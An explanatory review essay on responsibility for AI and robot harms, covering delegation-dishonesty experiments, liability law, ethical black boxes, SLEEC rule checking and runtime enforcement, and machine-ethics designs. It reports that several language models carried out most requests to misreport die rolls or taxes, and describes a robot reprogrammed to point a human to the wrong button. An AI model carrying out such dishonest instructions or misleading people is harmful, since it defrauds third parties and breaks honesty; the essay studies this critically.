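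*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments testing whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die showed. Honest reports paid 35 cents, and reporting all sixes paid 60.

In the first study, with 597 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves and others had to delegate the reports to a simple program. The second study had 801 participants and made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and the results were nearly the same:

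| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| The participant chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples to train the program | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the lie. The 15% may exaggerate the effect a little, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a participant who stopped a notch short of full accuracy may not have thought of it as lying. But the pattern held when the researchers renamed the ends of the dial, and when they compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into groups.

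The third and fourth studies examined who obeys a dishonest request. In the third, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human and one for a chatbot, and 975 others acted as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for humans and machines. In the fourth, 695 people earned money and then had it declared for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended slightly more cheating when they instructed a machine than a human.

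Human agents complied with requests to cheat much less often than language models did. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although they earned less if they refused. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instruction. A general reminder about honesty reduced cheating much less in the three newer models than in GPT-4. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

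No one in these experiments controlled a robot, nobody could get hurt, and the most anyone could gain on the die task was 25 cents. People may well be more careful with a cyclist's life than with a die roll, and engineers usually have to defend their settings to colleagues. The order of the results seems more likely to carry over to robots than their size. Few passengers would type "pass cyclists at 80 centimetres", but many might move a slider from "relaxed" to "quick" even if the effect on cyclists were the same. Researchers could test this cheaply by having people set up a simulated car with rules, examples or a slider and measuring how much room it leaves cyclists.

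Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their input. They also suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would prefer in future.

### The moral crumple zone

People who give vague instructions may escape blame, while somebody close to the accident gets too much of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

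When a delegated decision causes harm, the mistake of the person closest to it is the easiest to notice, and that person is often the easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Tempe crash, where the test car's operator was negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber. They see a similar danger for a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system.

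To make blame fairer, they separate four meanings of "responsible", based on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Causal responsibility means being one of the causes of a harm. A cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it.
- Role responsibility means having a task or a duty. A machine can have only tasks. An automated driving system, for example, has the task of driving while it is switched on, as *What's my role?* (2024) puts it.
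- Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay.
- Moral responsibility means that someone caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care.

Applied to the ship, the causal, role and moral questions give different answers for each party:

| | Part in the collision | Role | Moral responsibility |
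|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance software | Failed to identify the other vessel | A task only | None, because it can't choose |
| Owner | Let salt build up on the cameras | Duty to maintain them | Likely, since the danger was easy to foresee and prevent |
| Manufacturer | Judged the software safe to install | Duty to build a safe ship | Depends on whether it could have foreseen this failure |
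| Captain on shore | Sent no command | Duty to steer the ship | None for the missing command, but perhaps some for not warning the other crew |

Porter and colleagues also ask whether the person's role was fair. It should be clear, suited to the situation, achievable, and compatible with their other duties. Few drivers can take over instantly when required to, so failing to do so is weak grounds for blame.

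Liability may not follow moral responsibility. It could be very hard for the sailors' families to trace the software's failure to a particular person's mistake, so they might sue over the dirty cameras because that is easier to prove. The framework also doesn't settle how much blame each party deserves. It reduces a company's moral responsibility to that of its members, so a responsibility gap can reappear inside the company when knowledge is spread among many people, as it was with Boeing's MCAS.

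### The liability gap

For an injured person, compensation may matter more than blame. Burton and colleagues identify a liability gap, where the ordinary conditions for making somebody pay are not met and the victim bears the loss. They explain it using English law and consider it typical of countries with the same legal tradition.

Suppose a courier knocks someone over by cycling carelessly on the job. The courier is liable, and so is the employer under the rule of vicarious liability, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the company replaces the courier with a delivery robot that makes the same mistake, the robot can't be negligent in law because it isn't a legal person. Since no employee has done wrong, the company isn't vicariously liable. The victim has to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the robot, which is difficult if it followed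 the manufacturer's instructions.

Suing the manufacturer is possible but hard. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a victim need not prove fault but must prove that the product was defective. Burton and colleagues see several obstacles:

- The Act probably doesn't cover software unless it comes on a physical medium, which is a problem for updates sent over the internet.
- The manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its hands, as learned behaviour might.
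- It has another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The liability gap gives companies a reason to replace workers with machines even where the machines are more dangerous. Burton and colleagues want the law to be "tech neutral", so that a company pays for its robot's mistakes as it would for an employee's. They propose a form of vicarious liability that would serve only this purpose and give robots no rights.

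### British and European answers

In 2018, Parliament made insurers pay the victims of crashes that self-driving cars cause. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving car to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

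The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but still has duties such as having insurance. If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and a company that conceals safety information can be prosecuted. The government says it plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

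This removes much but not all of the moral crumple zone. The user-in-charge loses protection if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so within the allowed time. The Act requires that time to be long enough, and the car must handle the situation safely if the person doesn't respond. Whether this is fair will depend on how many seconds regulators accept.

The European Union has instead strengthened claims against manufacturers of almost all products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it removes several of the obstacles in the older law:

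- Software counts as a product, including AI systems and updates.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later if it still controls the product, for example through updates.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if it refuses.
- Courts can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

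Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can remove this defence in some cases. The old rules still apply to robots already on the market, so those rules will matter for years.

The British approach is quicker for victims but covers only road vehicles, so it wouldn't help the sailors' families. The European one covers a ship's software or a care robot, but the victim's claim still depends on a defect, even if a court presumes it. It also leaves the delivery company with most of its advantage, because the manufacturer has to pay and the company that replaced its couriers may not. Burton and colleagues had warned that stronger claims against manufacturers alone would not make the law neutral between robots and employees.

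### A flight recorder for robots

Courts can't apply any of these rules well without knowing what the machine did. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) argues that people trust airliners partly because independent investigators publicly examine every serious accident. It calls for similar investigations for robots, with a body like the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch for driverless cars.

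In 2017 they had proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would keep a continuous, time-stamped record of what the robot's sensors detected, its internal state and its actions. Ideally it would also record each decision and the reason for it. In the ship case, such a record could show when the link failed, how badly the salt had blurred the images and how the software classified the other vessel.

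Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues later tested the idea with staged accidents, such as an older person falling at home with a care robot. Volunteers played the people involved, and investigators combined the robot's records with interviews. The interviews matter because a robot's log can't show what the person was trying to do or had been told about the robot. A staged accident is a reasonable way to find out which records investigators need, but it can't show whether a manufacturer facing a lawsuit would hand those records over. A recorder in someone's home also stores a great deal about their private life, so somebody has to decide how long to keep the data and who may see it.

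The standard IEEE 7001, which Winfield helped to write, grades how transparent an autonomous system is. It has separate scales for users, the wider public, certification bodies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, because a log that is useful to an investigator would mean little to a patient. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets |
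|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains how the system behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A way to ask why the system just did something |
| 4 | A way to ask what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation, adapted to what the user needs |

The higher levels for investigators require a record of the system's main decisions and the reasons for them. The standard doesn't set the level a particular machine must reach, so a buyer or regulator has to specify it.

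Reasons are easier to record for some machines than for others. A planner like Geisslinger's calculates a score for each trajectory, and a black box recorder can store those scores. A learned policy may produce only a steering command, without a reason. In that case, investigators can replay the recorded images through a copy of the software, changing one detail at a time until the command changes. They can do this only if the company kept the exact version that was running when the accident happened.

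## Turning social and ethical norms into rules that can be checked

An investigator can explain an accident more easily if the robot follows written rules, because its log can show which rule applied. Finding a bad rule before it leads to harm is better still. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a way to write norms as rules that software can check for contradictions and gaps. They call these SLEEC rules, because the norms may be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless a given condition holds". Each "unless" clause, called a defeater, suspends or replaces the normal response.

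### From a principle to a rule

A robot can't follow an instruction to respect people's autonomy, any more than a car can follow one to be considerate to cyclists. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, therefore look for a stand-in, or proxy, that the robot can detect or carry out. Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. It has cameras and voice recognition, and it can open and close the curtains. A team of users, carers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists would write its rules like this:

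1. Choose the principles that matter for the job. The starting list is the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people. The team adds principles from law, professional codes and local custom.
2. Find a proxy for each principle, match it to something the robot can do, and write a simple rule. Following the user's instructions is one proxy for autonomy.
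3. Ask what could go wrong if the robot followed the rule.
4. If two principles conflict, decide which matters more in this setting.
5. Add a defeater, then go back to step 3 with the longer rule.

Autonomy gives the rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. But the neighbours might then see the user undressed, so the team adds a defeater for privacy, under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why if the user is undressed. This refusal could upset the user, so the team adds a second defeater, under which the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

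The second defeater is questionable. A very distressed person may be confused, and may later be horrified that the robot exposed them to the street. Offering a dressing gown first would probably be better. Townsend and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the people writing the rules. Another of their rules requires the robot to close the curtains before dressing someone, unless the room is on the third floor or above. That exception would fail if someone put up a tall building across the road.

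### Five stages from norms to a working robot

Writing the rules is only part of the job. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a process with five stages:

1. **Capabilities.** List what the robot can detect and do. A camera that detects falls also creates a privacy problem, so this list helps determine which norms matter.
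2. **Rules.** Write the rules with the people affected, for example by Townsend's method.
3. **Checking.** Use software to look for flaws in the rules, and fix them with the people who wrote them.
4. **Building.** Train the robot on examples that keep and break the rules, and add guardrails that constrain its actions while it runs.
5. **Verification.** Check that the robot's design obeys the rules.

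A team can return to an earlier stage, for example to add a sensor that a rule needs. If it still can't complete a stage, it cancels the robot. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because it stops a robot that might violate people's norms. They are right in principle, but a company that has spent years on a robot will be reluctant to cancel it unless a regulator or customer insists.

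The rules use a small formal language close to English, for example "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". Names that start with a capital letter refer to events, which happen at a moment. Names that start with a small letter, such as "humanAssents", refer to measures, which the robot reads when it needs them.

### A fall and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the process with ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Three of its rules, in plain words, are:

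| When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy: remind them later |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
| The robot detects a person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent: make no call for 4 minutes |

The smoke rule protects people from fire, and the exception to the fall rule protects a user who doesn't want strangers in the house. Each looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and doesn't assent to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds s minutes later.

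1. The fall rule forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4.
2. The smoke rule requires a call between minute s and minute s + 2.
3. The robot can't obey both rules if the forbidden period covers the whole of the required one, which happens when s + 2 ≤ 4.
4. The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall.

If the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot has to call by minute 3 but must not call until after minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot has until minute 5, so it can call after the ban ends.

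The paper's commentary doesn't match these rules. It describes a three-minute ban, and a conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. With a ban of that length, obeying both rules would be impossible only if the alarm sounded in the first minute. The mismatch is probably a slip, but it shows how easily people misjudge the way time limits interact, even in a set of three rules.

The fall rule has a second, more serious flaw. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot treats them like someone who has refused help. It must not call for help during the first four minutes, and after that no rule requires it to call.

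Calinescu and colleagues repair both flaws. They add a new measure, whether the user is responsive, and shorten the ban to one minute:

| Person on the floor | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

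The robot now needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned component to detect an answer.

The new measure is a clear improvement, but the shorter ban is harder to defend. The shorter ban removes the conflict because a robot that has to call within two minutes of an alarm can now wait until the ban ends. But it also cuts the protection for a user who says "please don't call anyone" from four minutes to one after every fall, including the great majority where there is no fire. The checker can verify that the contradiction is gone, but not whether the user has lost something important.

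It would be fairer to let the smoke alarm override the refusal, since a fire may endanger other people too, and otherwise respect the refusal in full. Calinescu and colleagues do give the smoke alarm a higher priority when they describe how the robot would apply the rules, which seems to make the shorter ban unnecessary.

The priority would also resolve a conflict that remains under the shorter ban. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds first, and the robot still hasn't called 90 seconds later, when the user falls and refuses help. The robot must then call within 30 seconds, but it is also banned from calling for a minute.

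### How the two checkers find flaws

One checker, SLEEC-TK, compares rules in pairs. It translates each rule into a model of the event sequences the rule allows, with a marker called a "tock" for each unit of time. A second program, called a model checker, explores the sequences that both rules allow. It looks for a point where the robot is stuck because calling would break one rule and waiting longer would break the other. It also finds pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

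The other checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines all the rules at once. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) turns each question about the rules into a search for a possible history, meaning a sequence of timed events. The program either finds such a history or proves that none exists.

| Possible flaw | History the program looks for | The flaw exists if |
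|---|---|---|
| A rule always conflicts with others | The rule applies, and the robot obeys every rule | There is no such history |
| A rule is redundant | The robot breaks this rule but obeys all the others | There is no such history |
| The rules are too restrictive | The robot obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose | There is no such history |
| The rules are insufficient | The robot obeys every rule and a stated harm still happens | There is such a history |

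The program also searches for conflicts that arise only in particular situations, like the fall and the fire. This search doesn't cover every kind of situational conflict, so it may miss some.

An example from Feng and colleagues shows why it helps to check the rules as a set. One rule requires a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The rules don't contradict each other, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the robot is meant to stay with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes, the rules are too restrictive. The program can find this problem only if somebody has written down that purpose.

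### A robot that finishes its errand first

The fifth stage checks whether the robot's design follows the rules. Engineers draw the robot's behaviour as a diagram, which software translates into the same kind of model as the rules. The software then searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but the rules forbid.

In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software produces this sequence:

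| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is mealtime, and the robot tells the user |
| 1 | The robot starts fetching ingredients, then detects the user on the floor |
| 4 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 6 | The user assents, and the robot calls for help |

The robot finishes its current job before making the call, so the call comes five minutes after it detects the fall, when the rule allows four. This is a realistic mistake, because finishing one job before starting the next is normally sensible. A team that tested falls only while the robot was idle would have missed it.

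The software checks a model of the robot, and in that model the clock starts when the robot detects a person on the floor. If the camera misses the fall, the clock never starts, so the robot breaks no rule however long the person lies there. The proof therefore depends on the robot's detector, and detectors of this kind often miss children in street images.

### Testing the tools on people

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a forest drone and a self-driving car. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The program still found 20 situational conflicts and eight redundant rules, in less than a minute per system. All nine sets of rules also allowed at least one thing that their writers agreed was bad.

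The conflicts would have been hard to find by hand because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of 20 or more. Most of the repairs (60%) added a rule and only 10% removed one, so sets of rules will tend to grow, and every new rule can create a new conflict.

This is good evidence that careful people write flawed rules and that the program finds some of the flaws. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could use the program, because the rule writers were also co-authors of the paper and there was no comparison group. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a version with an editor for writing rules and choosing which flaws to look for, and reports a preliminary study of eight users.

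Language models may help with two remaining problems. The first is that the checkers treat names as meaningless labels. Suppose that when its battery is low, a robot must mute its notifications and send the user a warning. A person would see the contradiction, but a checker treats them as unrelated actions. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 which of a robot's actions and measures were related, and it correctly suggested that these two contradict each other. Language models also suggest false relations, so a program filters out logically inconsistent suggestions and people review the rest.

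The second problem is that a model checker reports a conflict as a string of events and tocks, which means little to a lawyer or a nurse. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a language model to explain the conflict in ordinary words and suggest two repairs. In their test, two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to fix each set of rules containing deliberate mistakes. Both groups fixed all four problems with the language model and two out of four without it.

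Two groups are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of the suggested rules had syntax errors. The test also counted a problem as solved once the rules no longer conflicted. People can remove a conflict by deleting a rule or, as with the fallen user, by weakening a right. A language model that offers quick repairs could make this more tempting, so it ought to explain who gains and who loses from each repair.

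### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

Checking a design in advance is difficult if the robot contains learned components or if its rules will change later. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, instead put the rules in a separate program that watches the robot and intervenes. They call the system SLEEC@run.time, and it repeats four steps:

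1. **Monitor.** Convert the robot's sensor readings into the conditions that the rules use. A room at 26°C or above, for example, counts as too warm.
2. **Analyse.** Find out which rules apply and whether any defeaters hold.
3. **Plan.** Select the action that the rules require.
4. **Execute.** Translate the action into tasks for the robot, which replace whatever it had planned.

The robot first has to reach a state in which it can safely change tasks. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, a hospital could change them without rebuilding the robot.

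De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and diet:

| When | The robot | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is ready to train | Greets them in their language and starts | They want privacy: it closes the door first. The room is too warm: it asks to keep the door open |
| The patient agrees to an open door | Greets them and starts | |
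| The room is too warm and the patient wants the door closed | Closes the door and alerts a nurse | |
| The patient is not exercising | Shows the next exercise after a minute | They did too few repetitions: it encourages them. It has already done so: it asks what they want. They have a physical problem: it suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
| The patient complains of tiredness while exercising | Encourages them | They prefer silence |
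| Someone asks for the patient's data | Shares it | The patient has not consented, or the person is not authorised: it refuses and explains |
| The patient asks for food between meals | Explains why they can't eat yet | Their blood sugar is low: it brings an approved snack and informs a nurse |
| The patient is not ready for a meal | Reminds them | They are asleep: it wakes them gently. They are in REM sleep: it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. Their blood sugar may fall dangerously low: it alerts a nurse |
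| The patient is ready for a meal | Delivers it | They want something else: it explains the diet. Their training results allow a change, or they are very distressed: it brings an approved alternative |

In 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, the system always chose the action that the rules required. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for a care robot. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. These nine rules have 23 clauses, counting each normal response and each defeater, and the system could evaluate about 300 clauses in less than a third of a second.

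The tests show that the software follows its rules quickly, but the researchers supplied the conditions directly, so the robot didn't have to detect whether a patient was tired or distressed. They also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot. That prototype can't yet enforce time limits, so it couldn't guarantee a call within two minutes.

The order of the defeaters can matter a great deal. The system follows an interpretation from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translated SLEEC rules into classical logic. In De Sanctis and colleagues' version, a later defeater takes effect only if all the earlier ones also hold. If a patient is hurt but finishes the expected repetitions, the first defeater doesn't hold, so the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient stops early because of the injury, the robot starts by encouraging them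 to continue.

De Sanctis and colleagues intended the robot to try encouragement first, so that it wouldn't interrupt a session just because a patient lacked motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But in Calinescu and colleagues' definition of the same kind of rule, the last defeater that holds takes priority, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Under that definition, the robot would suspend the session and alert a nurse immediately, which is probably what a nurse reading the rule would expect. Two hospitals could therefore approve the same wording and get robots that treat an injured patient differently.

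Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews and found them generally clear and correct. One contributed to the rule about tiredness, and others improved the rules about warm rooms. But all four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. A patient might have asked why the robot encourages people who say they are tired, and a nurse might have asked how many alerts to expect in a shift.

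### What the rules can miss

A rule can be consistent, fast and verified and still fail the person it is meant to protect, partly because a proxy is narrower than the value it represents. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that rules about privacy don't capture everything that privacy means. Assent is a particularly weak proxy for autonomy for ALMI, whose users have cognitive impairments. A confused user may refuse help that they would want if they understood what had happened, and another may agree to anything the robot suggests. A human carer who knew the user could often tell whether the answer reflected what they wanted.

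Another reason is that the robot may misread the proxy. If it mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, it will register an unconscious user as responsive. Because the robot has heard no assent, the repaired rule then forbids it from making a call for one minute and doesn't require one after that. The same happens if the user can groan but not speak. The rule treats the absence of a yes as a refusal, and requiring a clear refusal before the robot holds back would be safer. Engineers also have to decide how much evidence counts as a response, much as they choose a threshold for detecting pedestrians.

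Many conditions are also matters of degree. Under the curtain rule, a user is either highly distressed or not, so a slight change in voice could reverse what the robot does. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This suits distress better than a yes or no, but somebody still has to decide how much distress outweighs a given loss of privacy.

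People may also disagree about the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues' experts couldn't agree whether refusing to share data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or just complies with the law. That dispute affected only a label, but a dispute about when to override a refusal of help would affect what the robot does. Townsend and colleagues don't expect discussion to resolve every conflict and accept that it may expose deeper ones, but they think the process still gives the result legitimacy. This is plausible if the people who will live with the robot take part and have real influence. Future users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose ALMI's tasks, but the evaluations of the rules relied mostly on academics and engineers.

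The hardest limit is that nobody can tell when a set of rules is complete. LEGOS-SLEEC can show that the rules fail to prevent a harm only if someone has described that harm. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when further refinement no longer increases confidence, but that depends on what the people involved can imagine. Calinescu and colleagues list the lack of a formal stopping criterion among the open problems. The SLEEC@run.time monitor also depends on completeness, because it treats the robot's situation as ethically acceptable whenever no rule applies, even if the rule writers overlooked that situation.

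A care home could keep looking for missing defeaters after the robot arrives, by recording each time a carer overrides the robot or a user complains and asking whether a rule should have covered the case.

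## Machines that weigh ethics while running, and the case against them

A SLEEC rule covers only the situations that its writers thought of. Researchers in machine ethics have tried to build machines that compare their options as they run and choose the most acceptable one. Three designs have had the most influence: the ethical governor of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology; the consequence engine of Alan Winfield, who co-wrote the white paper; and the ranked principles of the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher.

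### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin designed his governor for armed robots. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe separate software that stands between a robot's planner and its weapons. Suppose a drone detects enemy fighters who have gathered in a cemetery:

1. The planner proposes an attack.
2. The governor intercepts the proposal and assembles the evidence about the target and its surroundings.
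3. It checks the attack against constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement for the mission. Engineers write each constraint as a logical formula. One might forbid attacks on cemeteries.
4. If a constraint forbids the attack, the governor blocks it, has the planner look for another plan, and warns the operator which constraint the attack would have broken.
5. If nothing forbids the attack and the orders call for it, the governor looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians proportionate.

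A machine can easily check a formula once it has the facts, but getting the facts is much harder. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out this difficulty for two basic requirements of the laws of war. Discrimination means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality means not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Nallur knew of no ethical governor that could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality.

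Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use it, and that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback".

The same idea has a peaceful use. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a later robot that Arkin helped build. It monitors a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser, and can detect shouting, the patient getting up to leave, and advice to take a medicine. If the records show that the patient once reacted badly to that medicine, the robot warns the adviser.

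### Winfield's consequence engine

A governor contains prohibitions, whereas a consequence engine contains a simulator. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built one for a small wheeled robot. It repeats four steps, twice a second:

1. Take the current positions of the robot and of any humans nearby.
2. Simulate about 30 possible next actions, each for ten seconds ahead. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second is long enough.
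3. Score the danger of each outcome, for the robot and for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, choose the action that is least dangerous for the human.

The paper gives an example in which the robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
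|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the robot turns right, it bumps into the human at low speed, and the human doesn't reach the hole. This robot turns right, although one that considered only itself would turn left or stand still.

The team tested the engine with a virtual hole 60 cm square and other small robots in place of humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot saved it every time by driving into its path, which made the "human" swerve to avoid a collision.

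The researchers then added a second "human", at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The robot saved one "human" in 16 runs and both in three. In the other 14 (42%) it saved neither, although it had time to save one. The recordings show what Winfield calls dithering: the robot set off towards one "human", turned back towards the other after a later calculation, and reached neither in time.

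Winfield had not given the robot a rule for choosing between them because he wanted to test a balanced dilemma and thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. But the 14 failures don't seem to involve much of a dilemma. People may disagree about whom to save, but hardly anyone thinks it is better to save nobody. The experiment shows that a machine can make a defensible decision every half second and still behave terribly over ten seconds. The robot needed a rule to finish one rescue before considering another, and even choosing at random whom to save first would probably have worked in most of those runs.

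The "humans" were also easy to predict, because the researchers had programmed them to head straight for the hole. A real person might have seen the hole and be about to step round it, in which case the robot would knock into them needlessly. The robot had outside help too. Overhead cameras tracked everyone's position, a laptop ran the simulations, and the researchers told the robot where the hole was.

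### Ranked principles and a proof

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues published a design in 2016 that starts from a ranking of principles. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, explain how it works:

1. People put a list of principles in order, with "do no harm" above "do not damage property", for example.
2. The machine collects the plans available to it.
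3. Other software labels each plan with the principles it would break.
4. The machine chooses the plan that is least unethical according to the ranking.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft loses engine power and can reach three landing sites. Landing on a busy road would harm people, landing in a market garden would destroy a greenhouse, and landing at a closed airfield would break aviation rules. If the ranking puts people first, property second and aviation rules third, the aircraft goes to the airfield. If the airfield is out of reach, it lands on the greenhouse.

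This design is attractive because engineers can prove how it will behave using a model checker, the kind of program that finds conflicts between SLEEC rules. Three plans and three principles give nine true-or-false labels, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. A model checker can go through all of them and prove, as no number of test flights could, that the machine never picks a plan when one with a less serious violation is available.

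The proof covers only the choice between labelled plans. If the software wrongly labels the road as empty, the aircraft can land on it without contradicting the proof. Nallur objects that the method assumes both that engineers have foreseen the context and that only one plan could apply. The objection about context is fair, but the other seems mistaken, since the machine's purpose is to choose between plans.

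No landing is completely safe, so someone also has to decide what chance of harm is small enough to ignore, as with a rulebook for a self-driving car.

### A helpful robot turned harmful

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily someone could turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. They used two humanoid robots. The first played a human who had to choose between two buttons, one with a reward and one with a penalty. The second was a helper that had information about which button carried the reward.

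About once a second, the helper compared five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and gave each of them a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. At the wrong button, d is 0 and q is about 0.08. If d is 1, q is almost exactly 1. The helper then combined the two scores into one total and chose the action with the highest total. The researchers produced three different characters by changing the single line of code that calculates the total:

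| Version | Total score | If the "human" heads for the right button | If the "human" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Doesn't interfere | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | The helper's own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

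The aggressive version uses all the abilities that made the helper useful, including predicting what the "human" will do and changing it. Nallur adds that a typing error in such code could reverse a robot's priorities.

The "human" was programmed to go wherever the helper pointed, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would be fooled. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it could work, but they thought this was unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that laws have to prevent misuse because engineering can't.

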